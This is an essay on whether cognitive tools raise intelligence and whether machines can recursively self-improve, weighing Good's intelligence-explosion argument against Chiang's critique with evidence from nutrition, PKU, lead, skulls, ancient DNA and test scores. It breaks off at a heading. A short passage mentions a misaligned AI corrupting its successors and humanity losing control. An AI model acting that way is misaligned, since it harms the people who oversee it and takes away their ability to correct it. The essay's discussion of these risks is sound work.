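# Whether tools can make their makers more intelligent, and whether machines can improve their own intelligence

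## What does it mean to become more intelligent?

People have made ever more powerful tools for thinking, from numerals and writing to the computer, but many hold that none of these tools made people more intelligent than their ancestors. Some, including the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, conclude that a computer will not make itself more intelligent either. The opposing idea, which dates from around 1960, is that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one. That machine would design a better one still, and the series could run far past human intelligence. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI. It was theoretical for decades, but *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists several start-ups that now work on it, including one called Recursive, and the largest AI companies discuss it openly. Much of the disagreement depends on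 what "more intelligent" means.

### A sum with and without paper

With pen and paper, a person can multiply 347 by 586 in about a minute by working out 347 × 6 = 2,082, 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 500 = 173,500, then adding the results to get 203,342. Without paper, most people fail even though they know every step, because they lose a digit while trying to keep earlier results in mind and work out the next one. The person does all the arithmetic in both cases, but the paper holds the intermediate results. Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, an essay on thinking that extends beyond the head, calls this a surrogate short-term memory.

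A person with pen and paper can solve problems that the same person can't solve without them, so in that sense the tools make the person more intelligent. But without the paper, a sum is as hard for that person as it was before.

Perkins would have psychologists study the person and the surroundings as one system, which he calls the "person-plus", alongside the bare "person-solo". His example is a student with a well-kept notebook on medieval history. If the student can find an idea in the notebook about as easily as in memory, he asks, why should it matter which side of the skull the idea is on? He concedes that the best notebook is not fully equivalent to facts learned by heart. (Some philosophers go further than Perkins and count the notebook as part of the mind.)

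Groups further complicate the question. An engineer designing a bridge relies on colleagues as well as strength tables, drawings and design software, so Perkins suggests the term "people-plus" for the whole team and its equipment. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman holds that thinking is largely a group activity. In a release from the Illinois News Bureau, he gives the example of patients, who rely on their doctors even though the doctors do not pass on everything they know.

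At least three things can improve. The first is unaided ability, which is what a person can learn or solve without tools. The second is what a person can do with a cognitive tool, such as numerals, writing, a map or a computer. The third is collective capability, which is what a group or a civilisation can do with its members, knowledge and tools together. These can change independently. If an insurance firm gives every clerk a calculator, it processes more claims the same week, while the clerks' mental arithmetic may stay the same or get worse.

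### Effects with a tool and effects of a tool

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, the better performance people achieve while working in partnership with it, from effects *of* a technology, which carry over when they later work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a metronome. A pianist may play more rhythmically while it ticks, which is an effect with the metronome. An effect of the metronome would be an improvement in the pianist's own sense of rhythm that remains when playing without it.

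Using a tool can improve or weaken what a person can do without it. Someone who writes out long multiplications every day might get better at doing them mentally, because the practice fixes the times tables and the order of the steps in memory, or might get worse, because they lose the habit of holding digits in mind. Their written work would look the same either way, so only a test without paper would show which had happened. A study that tests people only while they use the tool therefore cannot show that the tool changed the people themselves, however large the gain.

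Salomon and colleagues argue that both effects depend on how mindfully a person engages with the tool. Perkins rejects the belief, which he calls the "fingertip effect," that people will make good use of a tool as soon as it is within reach. He cites studies in which school students used word processors to correct spelling and polish sentences, but hardly ever to rearrange a text. Experienced writers did rearrange their texts, and had done so by hand before they owned a word processor. If Perkins is right, what people gain with a tool depends partly on their unaided ability, so that ability matters even where everyone uses tools.

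Salomon and colleagues also ask whether intelligence belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and tool. One view stresses how well the partnership performs, and the other stresses the "cognitive residue" it leaves in the person. Which of these we call intelligence is partly a choice of words, but how large the residue is, and whether it is positive, are empirical questions.

### Three definitions of intelligence

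Psychologists who measure intelligence mostly measure something close to the person-solo. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Scores on tests of vocabulary, number series, block puzzles and memory are also nearly all positively correlated. General intelligence, or *g*, is the common factor that researchers infer from this pattern, and an IQ score estimates where a person stands on it relative to others of the same age.

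Because *g* is derived from differences between people, it is poorly suited to measuring whether everybody has become more intelligent. A change that raised everyone's abilities equally would leave the correlations between scores on different tests unchanged. IQ scores would not show the change either once test publishers had reset the average to 100, as they do with each new edition. Detecting it requires comparing raw scores on the same test across generations. The evidence for *g* also comes from humans, so whether machines' abilities correlate in the same way has to be tested separately.

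Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit a person, an animal or a program. In 2007 they proposed that intelligence is an agent's ability to reach goals across a wide range of environments, and they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no general procedure finds K, but by this definition an agent becomes more intelligent by earning more reward in more environments. The formula doesn't specify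 where the agent ends, so the agent could be a person alone or a person with a pen.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill. A system with enough built-in knowledge or practice can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, but that skill reflects its programmers' work or the amount of its training. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. If two pupils who began with the same knowledge reach the same mark in algebra, one after ten hours of lessons and the other after a hundred, they have equal skill, but the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition.

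The worry behind Chollet's definition predates it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good remarked that a computer would sometimes beat a chess grandmaster merely with a stored opening trap, and called this "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions, too many for a program to rely on memorised openings.

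A single event can therefore be a gain in intelligence on one definition and no gain at all on another.

| Event | Test scores and *g* | Reaching goals in many environments | Efficiency in acquiring new skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person gets pen and paper for long multiplication | No gain if the test allows no paper | A gain if the agent is the person plus the paper; none if it is the person | None, unless taking notes makes later learning quicker |
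| A pupil practises one type of test puzzle for a month | The score on that test rises; *g* need not | Very little | None: practice bought the skill |
| A chess program receives a store of openings | Made for people, so hard to apply | A gain in one environment | None |
| A company makes the same AI system ten times cheaper to run | Hard to apply | None for one copy; perhaps a gain for ten copies working together | None for one copy |

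Most of the argument about tools concerns the first row. Two people who disagree about whether writing made people more intelligent may agree on every fact there and differ only over whether tools count as part of the agent. They disagree about the facts if only one of them thinks that years of reading and writing change what a person can do without tools.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

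Good's 1965 paper is the starting point for most later writing on self-improving machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition when they quote him.

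He had been blunter about the stakes in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

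Good recalled a 1946 suggestion by the mathematician M. H. A. Newman that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". Until an ultraintelligent machine existed, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in close partnership. A computer used as rough paper is a tool like the pen in the multiplication example. The intelligence explosion begins only when the machine does the designing itself, and the dispute is largely about whether we can learn anything about that case from centuries of using tools such as pen and paper.

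Good took for granted that the process would repeat. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells out this repetition, in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each has to be better than the last at AI research in particular. Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some step in the loop becomes a bottleneck.

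Good compared his machine with any one man, however clever, but advanced computers are designed by companies with thousands of staff and all their equipment. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still fall short of the industry that built it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter helped to write, sets a higher standard for superintelligence, requiring a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Many copies of Good's machine might meet that standard together, but that would be a gain in collective capability, which needs a separate argument.

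### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system helps make a better system, which is then better at making the next. An intelligence explosion is RSI that accelerates until machines far exceed human intelligence. RSI could go on for years without becoming an explosion, or it could gradually stop.

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in very different ways. Cunningham and colleagues note that some count any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include nearly every technology, while others require the technology to have fully automated its own improvement. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, reports the same split among the leading AI companies. Ord's definition is very broad. It applies whether humans do almost all the work or none of it,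 whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains grow explosively or fizzle out. By that definition, RSI has already begun, because developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, follow a stricter tradition. They reserve the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for a system that improves its capacity to improve itself, and borrow a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is a computer virus that rewrites its own code without getting better at anything. The next is a program that uses a fixed search method to find better and better neural network designs. Yampolskiy calls this weak RSI and expects diminishing returns from it because the search method never changes. In strong RSI,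 the method of improvement also improves. The distinction between weak and strong RSI resembles Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire skill.

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" is no more settled. Cunningham and colleagues define it mathematically, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and thinks researchers who use such models expect them to stop matching reality before then. He adds that several recent models track how cheaply an AI system does its work, but not its intelligence. These models describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of artificial workers keeps growing but their quality stays the same, as in the last row of the table above.

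The self-improvement loop requires skill at AI research, not intelligence in the broad sense of Legg and Hutter. Cunningham and colleagues allow for systems that rapidly get better at optimising AI while their value in the rest of the economy lags. A machine might therefore improve at AI research and still have disappointing general intelligence, at least for a while.

The question bears on catastrophic risk. Ord argues that RSI would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and society's ability to respond, and could let a single AI with the wrong aims corrupt all its successors. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) name the worst outcomes as extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence over the future, but insist that evidence of serious harm does not by itself show a complete path to any of them. OpenAI, which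 pursues RSI as a goal, said in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

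## What is the argument that tools never made people more intelligent?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Ted Chiang (2021), in the New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, compares this argument to St Anselm's eleventh-century argument for God, which defines God as the greatest being anyone can imagine and concludes that such a being must exist. Chiang thinks both arguments rely too heavily on their definitions, so he asks what an intelligence explosion would look like in people.

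### From an IQ of 300 to an IQ of 350

Chiang describes intelligence by IQ because believers in an intelligence explosion assume that a single number can usefully capture intelligence, and IQ is the familiar one. He does not endorse IQ tests. In the human version of Good's process, a person with an IQ of 300 can work out how to raise a person's IQ from 300 to 350. The person with an IQ of 350 then solves the harder problem of reaching 400, and so on.

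Chiang sees no sign that intelligence works this way. Many people have IQs of 130 and a few have 160, but he says none of them has been able to raise someone's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. Nobody has made animals more intelligent either. Perhaps raising anyone's intelligence takes an IQ of 300, a threshold people haven't reached. Even then, Chiang replies, such a person might at most bring everyone else up to 200. That would be an amazing achievement, but the process would stop there.

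No test could measure an IQ of 300. IQ is a relative score with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, so 300 would be more than thirteen standard deviations above the average. The size of the steps is therefore arbitrary. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang on a personal blog, asks why each step should be 50 points. If a person with an IQ of 300 can produce a person with an IQ of 301, fifty repetitions will reach 350.

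That works only if the gain from each step doesn't shrink. If the first gain is one point and each later gain is half the one before, the total never exceeds two points. The blog assumes steady gains and Chiang raises the possibility of a plateau, but neither gives evidence about how the gains would change.

### Numerals, wrenches and calculus

Chiang accepts one case of recursive self-improvement, human civilisation. He sees no reason to think that people born ten thousand years ago were less intelligent than people born today, and says they had exactly the same ability to learn. The difference is that people today inherit thousands of cognitive tools, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates.

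Chiang's main example is Arabic numerals. Someone using them to multiply 347 by 586 can line the digits up in columns, because a digit's position shows whether it stands for units, tens or hundreds. In Roman numerals the same problem is CCCXLVII times DLXXXVI, and the symbols don't line up. The person with Arabic numerals has the advantage in a multiplication contest, but Chiang wouldn't call that person smarter. Someone with a wrench will also tighten a bolt better than someone with pliers, but that doesn't make them stronger. To compare their strength, we have to give both the same tool, and he thinks the same rule applies to intelligence.

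Chiang's wrench comparison works well for tools that people pick up and put down, but less well for tools that take years to learn. Turning one bolt doesn't strengthen a mechanic's arms, but turning bolts for ten years may. The comparison describes a single use, so it can't show whether years of written arithmetic have a similar lasting effect on the mind.

Chiang makes the same argument about Isaac Newton. Calculus did not make Newton more intelligent, since he must have been very intelligent already to invent it. It let him solve problems that he couldn't solve before, but the rest of humanity gained more. Later mathematicians could solve those problems too, and then used calculus to devise more powerful methods. On this account, many people keep improving the methods over generations, even if none of them is more intelligent than Newton. Chiang calls the result a technological explosion,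 and thinks "intelligence explosion" is the wrong name for it.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Chiang doesn't number his steps, but the human side of his essay can be rebuilt like this:

1. One person is more intelligent than another only if they do better when both have the same tools. (Definition)
2. People born ten thousand years ago had the same ability to learn as people born today. (Empirical)
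3. Since then, people have invented thousands of cognitive tools and used the earlier ones to invent later ones. (Empirical)
4. So tools have raised the capability of civilisation without making individuals more intelligent. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. No individual, however intelligent, has been able to raise the intelligence of another. (Empirical)
6. So recursive improvement happens in civilisation, and we have no example of it in individual minds. (From 4 and 5)
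7. Machine intelligence is enough like human intelligence for the human record to be a guide to it. (Analogy)
8. So we lack good reason to believe that a machine will set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. (From 6 and 7)

The first premise is a choice about how to define words. Anyone who counts the numerals as part of the thinker will reject that premise, and therefore step 4.

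Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise, but the second is an empirical claim, and Chiang offers no evidence for it beyond saying that there is no reason to believe otherwise. Even if it is true, step 4 follows only if adults, and not just babies, are equal in unaided ability. Two babies with the same ability to learn can grow into adults of different unaided ability if one of them spends years with tools that train the mind. Genetic evidence is relevant to whether the babies are equal, and a century of test scores to whether the adults are.

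Step 7, which Chiang never states outright, extends the conclusion from people to machines. Without it, the first six steps imply nothing about computers, even if they are all true. Chiang also makes arguments about software itself that don't depend on human history, including one about compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions).

Chiang concludes only that we lack good justification for believing in an intelligence explosion. He says he has not proved one impossible, and he doubts that anyone could. Anselm's critics can likewise reject his proof of God's existence without trying to show that there is no God. At the end of the essay, Chiang predicts that machines will never far surpass human intelligence, but these premises don't support that stronger claim. Good evidence of machines improving themselves would overturn his more modest conclusion, regardless of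 whether tools ever made people more intelligent.

### Iodine, phenylketonuria and lead

Premise 5 is the easiest to test, because medicine has been trying to protect or restore intelligence for a century.

The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones, and the developing brain needs those hormones. American salt producers began adding iodine in 1924. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used military data from the two world wars to compare people born before and after the change, in places where iodine was naturally scarce or plentiful. They estimate that iodised salt raised IQ by about one standard deviation, or 15 points, in the most deficient quarter of the population. (It also caused trouble: thyroid-related deaths rose sharply, mostly among older people in deficient areas.)

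Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, mostly find smaller effects. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* covered supplement trials and observational studies. In *Correction*, Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2014) fixed a statistical error in that paper and put the effect of supplements at half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points. The two randomised trials gave nearly the same figure as the eight non-randomised ones. However, the original paper noted small samples, possible dropout and poor control of confounding factors.

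The estimates are higher where iodine deficiency is severe. *Benefits of Docosahexaenoic Acid, Folic Acid, Vitamin D and Iodine*, a review of nutrition in pregnancy and breastfeeding, describes a meta-analysis of 37 Chinese studies. Children in severely deficient areas without supplements scored about 12 points below children in areas with enough iodine, and supplements during pregnancy recovered 8.7 points. Zimmermann (2012) considers it uncertain whether mild deficiency in the mother lowers the child's intelligence at all.

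The effect is much larger in phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited condition. People with PKU can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, so it builds up in the blood and damages the brain. Widaman and Helm (2025), in *Genes, Environments, and the Development of Intelligence in Children*, put the average IQ of a child with PKU on a normal diet at about 50 by age two. A child who starts a low-phenylalanine diet within about two weeks of birth, and stays on it, can expect normal intellectual development.

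"Normal" slightly overstates the results of early treatment. Romani, Huijbregts and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of cognitive outcomes in children and adults with early treated phenylketonuria*, found that people treated early still scored about half a standard deviation below controls on cognitive tests. O'Sullivan, Tomazos and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, report average IQs between 94 and 104 across eleven studies of treated children. Several of these researchers work for a drug company, and they conclude that patients need better treatments. But the averages they report for treated children are still more than 40 points above Widaman and Helm's average for untreated children.

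The dose matters as well. *Phenylalanine blood levels and clinical outcomes in phenylketonuria* (2007), a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that among early-treated patients, each extra 100 micromoles of phenylalanine per litre of blood during childhood predicted an IQ 1.3 to 3.1 points lower. We'd expect a graded relation like this if phenylalanine itself does the damage.

Lead also lowers intelligence. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies that followed them from birth or infancy. After adjustment for other factors, IQ was 6.9 points lower at a blood lead level of 30 micrograms per decilitre than at 2.4. More than half of that difference, 3.9 points, occurred between 2.4 and 10, so even low exposure appears to do harm. The studies were observational, so families with more lead in their homes may differ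 from others in ways the adjustment missed.

### Adding ability or preventing damage

None of these measures gave a healthy, well-nourished person more ability than they would otherwise have had. A baby who starts the PKU diet in the first two weeks never has an IQ of 50, so the diet prevents a loss. Chiang could fairly answer that he was asking about raising a person's IQ from 70 to 100.

However, Schuett (2000), writing in the newsletter National PKU News, describes a gain almost as large as the one that Chiang says nobody has achieved. Richard Koch and colleagues followed up people who were diagnosed late, at an average age of eight. The 28 who had kept to the diet ever since had an average IQ of 44 at diagnosis and 73 at follow-up. The average for six others who were never treated fell from 43 to 18.

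Koch's group was small and was not randomly assigned, and families who saw improvement may have been more likely to persist with the diet. Widaman and Helm call the early loss irreversible. But *The complete European guidelines on phenylketonuria* state that patients may regain some lost IQ, especially in the first four to six years of life, so the gain in Koch's group is probably at least partly real.

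Iodine may also help after the early years. *The role of nutrition in children's neurocognitive development, from pregnancy through childhood* cites trials in Albania and New Zealand in which supplements improved the reasoning scores of mildly deficient children aged 10 to 13. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, is more cautious about such trials, which are small, use different tests and give inconsistent results.

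An attempt to repair the effects of lead on children's intelligence failed. *The Effect of Chelation on Blood Pressure in Lead-Exposed Children* describes a trial in which doctors randomly gave 780 lead-exposed toddlers either succimer, a drug that removes lead from the body, or a placebo. Succimer lowered the children's blood lead for several months but had no effect on their IQ three or five years later. In *Succimer Chelation Improves Learning, Attention, and Arousal Regulation in Lead-Exposed Rats*, Stangle, Smith and colleagues (2006) found that the drug repaired damage in lead-exposed rats, improving their learning, but did not enhance unexposed rats and left them with lasting impairments.

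So premise 5 is false as it stands. People have raised the intelligence of others whose low IQ had a known chemical cause, in a few cases by about as much as Chiang asks for. Schooling aside, these cases don't refute the narrower claim that no one has raised a healthy person's intelligence far above the normal range. Chiang needs the narrower claim, because an intelligence explosion requires gains beyond that range.

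His reasoning from the low end of the scale is weaker. He expects the problem to be easier there, as the first few are in a series of increasingly hard maths puzzles. But an IQ of 50 caused by phenylalanine responds to a diet, while doctors have nothing to treat when an IQ of 85 has no identifiable cause. The difficulty depends on why the score is low, so the score alone is a poor guide to it. This also counts against the believers' tidy sequence from 300 to 350 to 400.

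The history of PKU supports Chiang in another way. *Can untreated PKU patients escape from intellectual disability?* (van Vliet, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that Følling linked the disability to phenylalanine in the 1930s, Bickel showed in the 1950s that an early diet could prevent it, and Guthrie developed a test for mass screening in the 1960s. These researchers built on one another's work over three decades, as Chiang says people do, and no single genius was responsible for raising anyone's IQ. But their work changed what individual children could do with no tool at hand, so improving civilisation and improving individual minds are less separate than step 6 suggests.

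### Whether improving a mind requires understanding it

Chiang also argues that improving a mind should be so hard because people don't understand minds. He repeats a remark, credited to the IBM engineer Emerson Pugh, that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. His evidence is *C. elegans*, a microscopic roundworm. Biologists have sequenced its genome, traced the cell divisions behind each of its 959 body cells and mapped every connection among its 302 neurons, but they still can't fully explain its behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 285 million times as many as the worm.

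The worm shows that a complete wiring diagram is not enough for complete understanding, but PKU suggests that improvement doesn't require it. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that scientists still do not fully understand how phenylalanine harms the brain, seventy years after Bickel's diet. Doctors only had to know which substance to keep out. Once it is gone, a child's brain can largely develop as other brains do, but someone who wanted to take a brain beyond the normal range would have no established course of development to rely on.

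Chiang addresses the objection that people might improve a system without understanding it. He says this assumes there are "intelligence knobs" that we only need to find and turn, and he isn't sure there are many good candidates. He considers one, faster hardware, and argues that a program as able as an average programmer would not make a research breakthrough just by running a hundred times faster.

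Evolution improved brains without any understanding. Animals varied, some variants left more offspring, and their young inherited the differences. Over hundreds of millions of years, this produced the human brain from far simpler nervous systems. Engineers also use machine learning to build systems they don't fully understand. They give a neural network examples and a measure of error, and a training program adjusts the network's millions or billions of internal numbers in small steps to reduce the error. The engineers choose the procedure but not the final numbers, which they often can't explain.

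*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* therefore treats computing power as the main way to make a machine more intelligent. Its author, who disclaims expert knowledge, points out that developers can give a network more computing power, but nobody can attach a second brain to their own. Chiang's example of a programmer who works a hundred times faster doesn't address this argument, because he imagines a finished program running faster, while extra computing power during training can produce a more capable program.

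Both evolution and training show that improvement without understanding is possible, so Chiang's worm example is weak evidence. But both also need an evaluator, a test or signal that determines which changes count as improvements. Evolution uses survival and reproduction, and its search involved an enormous number of lives. Training uses a measure of error, which is easy to define for chess or a quiz. Chiang asks what the measure would be for a program that must handle every kind of problem, including kinds nobody has met before. He says some improvement in generality is presumably possible, but he wants an argument for the view that such improvement has essentially no limit.

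Good's argument requires only enough improvement to leave people far behind, so it can hold even if improvement has a limit. The blog's author grants that there may be a limit but sees no reason why it should lie near the human level. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the limit is far above that level either. The author also suggests that an outside observer could measure how well a system generalises and train it on that measure, without anyone, including the system, knowing how it generalises. This approach requires a good measure of intelligence instead of an understanding of it. If the measure is poor, training can produce a system that scores well but fails on problems outside the test.

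## Has human intelligence changed since writing was invented?

Direct measurements of intelligence go back little more than a century, to the first practical test, which Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published in France in 1905. For earlier periods, researchers depend on indirect evidence, mainly skulls and ancient DNA. Written records are of limited use. Babylonian scribes solved quadratic equations nearly four thousand years ago, but they were a small, highly trained minority, and their tablets don't show how an average farmer would have done with the same training.

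Writing appeared in Mesopotamia a little over five thousand years ago. Chiang's premise is that people born ten thousand years ago, roughly when farming was beginning, had the same ability to learn as people today. A genetic change in that ability that ended six thousand years ago would contradict the premise, but could not have been caused by writing.

### Whether brains have shrunk

Brain size nearly quadrupled over six million years of human evolution, but many anthropologists think that it has shrunk since the last Ice Age. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) tried to date the decline by fitting a line to the volumes of 985 skulls from the past ten million years, allowing its slope to change at certain dates. The last change they found was a steep drop that began about 3,000 years ago (95% confidence interval 5,000 to 1,000 years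 ago).

That date would put the drop after the invention of writing, and DeSilva and colleagues suggest the two are connected. Brains use a lot of energy, and people may have managed with smaller ones once they could store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions as a group. The researchers compare this with ants, whose colonies solve problems that no single ant could. If they are right, shared knowledge and cognitive tools made civilisation more capable while making individual brains smaller. However, the skulls they studied can at most show when brain size changed, and they offer their explanation as a hypothesis.

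Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reanalysed the same skulls and found no drop. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, and only 23 dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that matters most. Those 23 came from places as far apart as Algeria, England, China and Kenya, although complex societies arose at different times in different places. To stop the recent skulls from dominating, they averaged the skulls within each century. They found no significant change at or near 3,000 years ago, and concluded that human brain size has been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

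DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk*. They accepted that their sample leaned heavily towards recent skulls, but objected to averaging by century, which gives one unusual skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. After revising their data, they reported that *Homo sapiens* skulls from before 11,700 years ago averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres, compared with roughly 1,300 to 1,350 for modern people, depending on the modern sample. They also cited 19 earlier studies that reported a decrease, including Maciej Henneberg's study of more than 14,000 skulls.

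The case for some reduction is fairly strong, since so many samples point the same way. The evidence that it happened 3,000 years ago is much weaker, because comparing the two ends of the timeline can't show when the change happened, and the older end consists of 136 fossils spread over nearly 300,000 years.

Even a well-dated reduction in brain size would be weak evidence of a change in intelligence. DeSilva and colleagues put the volume of Albert Einstein's brain case at about 1,291 cubic centimetres, slightly below their modern average. Among living people, brain size is only loosely related to test scores. In 2015 the psychologist Jakob Pietschnig and others pooled the available studies and found a correlation of about 0.24. If that relation also held across millennia, a fall of one standard deviation in brain volume, about what DeSilva and colleagues report, would predict a loss of 0.24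 × 15, or 3.6 IQ points. There is no good reason to assume it did, because body size, diet and the organisation of the brain may have changed too. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that culture and technology advanced while brains were shrinking.

### What ancient DNA shows

DNA is a more direct record of what people inherited. Geneticists compare the DNA of many living people with a trait such as their intelligence-test results, and estimate how strongly each genetic variant is associated with a higher or lower result. Nearly all of these effects are tiny. A person's polygenic score is the sum of their variants, each weighted by its estimated effect.

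*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) examined the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. It looked for directional selection, in which a genetic variant becomes steadily more or less common because it affects survival or the number of children. Migration can look like selection, because newcomers with different variants change how common each variant is. The researchers therefore tested whether the date at which people lived helped predict their variants after accounting for ancestry.

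The results for height show how much the correction matters. Without it, the polygenic score seemed to have changed over time, and the chance of a trend that strong arising at random was less than one in 10^150. The trend was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

The score for intelligence tests still rose, by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, give or take about 0.12. The scores for household income and years of schooling also rose, while the score for brain volume showed no trend. Most of the rise happened before about 2,000 years ago, over several thousand years before writing and some three thousand after it. Writing is an unlikely cause, because very few people could read for most of that time.

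Akbari and colleagues worried that some effect of migration remained after their correction, so they checked the result for schooling in two more ways. They estimated the variants' effects in East Asians, whose population history is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and found the trend again. They also used family-based studies, which separate the effect of a person's own genes from the effect of the home their parents made. The trend appeared there too, but the evidence for it was weak because those studies are small.

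So in this region, variants that are associated with higher test scores today probably became more common. This is evidence against the claim that nothing relevant has changed in ten thousand years, but it doesn't mean that people became more intelligent.

### Why the score does not measure ancient intelligence

The 0.74 is in standard deviations of the genetic score, so it does not translate into 11 IQ points (0.74 × 15). If the score accounts for 5% of the differences in test results among people today, one standard deviation of the score corresponds to about 0.22 standard deviations in test results (the square root of 0.05), or 3.4 IQ points. A rise of 0.74 would then correspond to about 2.5 points.

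Even those 2.5 points would be a prediction about people with ancient variants who grew up in a modern industrial society. There, a variant may raise test scores by helping a child sit through lessons. Ten thousand years ago there were no lessons, so the same variant may have had a different effect or none. Akbari and colleagues tried to find out whether selection had favoured the cognitive part of success at school or other traits that contribute to it, such as persistence, but couldn't separate them.

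Selection may also have acted on a different trait. Many genetic variants affect several traits, and the ones behind the rising scores overlap heavily with variants that lower traits linked to type 2 diabetes. If farming favoured people who stored less fat, the variants that now predict test scores might have spread because they also reduced fat storage.

Modern polygenic scores have a further problem when applied to ancient DNA. Geneticists often don't know which variant causes an effect, so they use a nearby one that people usually inherit with it. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, explains that these patterns of joint inheritance differ between populations, including past ones. A marker that works in modern Britain may therefore be unreliable for a Bronze Age herder. Polygenic scores also leave out non-genetic influences, such as iodine and lead,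 which can shift a child's IQ by several points.

The same problems rule out using these scores to rank living populations. Effects estimated in one population predict less well in another, population history can create differences in scores unrelated to ability, and the scores contain no information about differences in schooling, health or wealth. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* states that the results do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter. There is also no reason to think the process was unique to Europe. Hawks mentions a preprint led by Alison Barton, in which the same group found a similar pattern of selection in 1,800 ancient genomes from East Asia.

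### The rise in test scores

Evidence about the past century is much better. In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn published a comparison of IQ scores over time in 14 countries. Scores had risen in all of them, usually by 5 to 25 points in a generation. Some of his best data came from the Dutch army, which had given successive groups of 18-year-old men the same test of abstract patterns. Their average score rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. Psychologists now call this kind of rise the Flynn effect.

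*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Overall IQ rose by an average of 0.28 points a year, or about 29 points over the period. Gains were largest on fluid tests, which measure reasoning about unfamiliar material (0.41 points a year), and smallest on crystallised tests, which measure acquired knowledge such as vocabulary (0.21). Adults gained more than children. In Europe, gains were smaller around the Second World War, and the average gain across all the samples has shrunk in recent decades.

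Genes cannot explain a rise this fast, since a generation or two is too short for selection to change the average so much. The rise is also hard to interpret as an equal rise in intelligence. The psychologist Ulric Neisser calculated that American children of 1932 would have had an average IQ of about 80 by the standards of the 1990s, and that nearly a quarter of them would have counted as intellectually deficient, which is an implausibly high share. In 1987 Flynn argued that if the Dutch gains were gains in real intelligence, the Netherlands should have been enjoying a cultural renaissance too great to overlook. He found no sign of one.

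### The reversal

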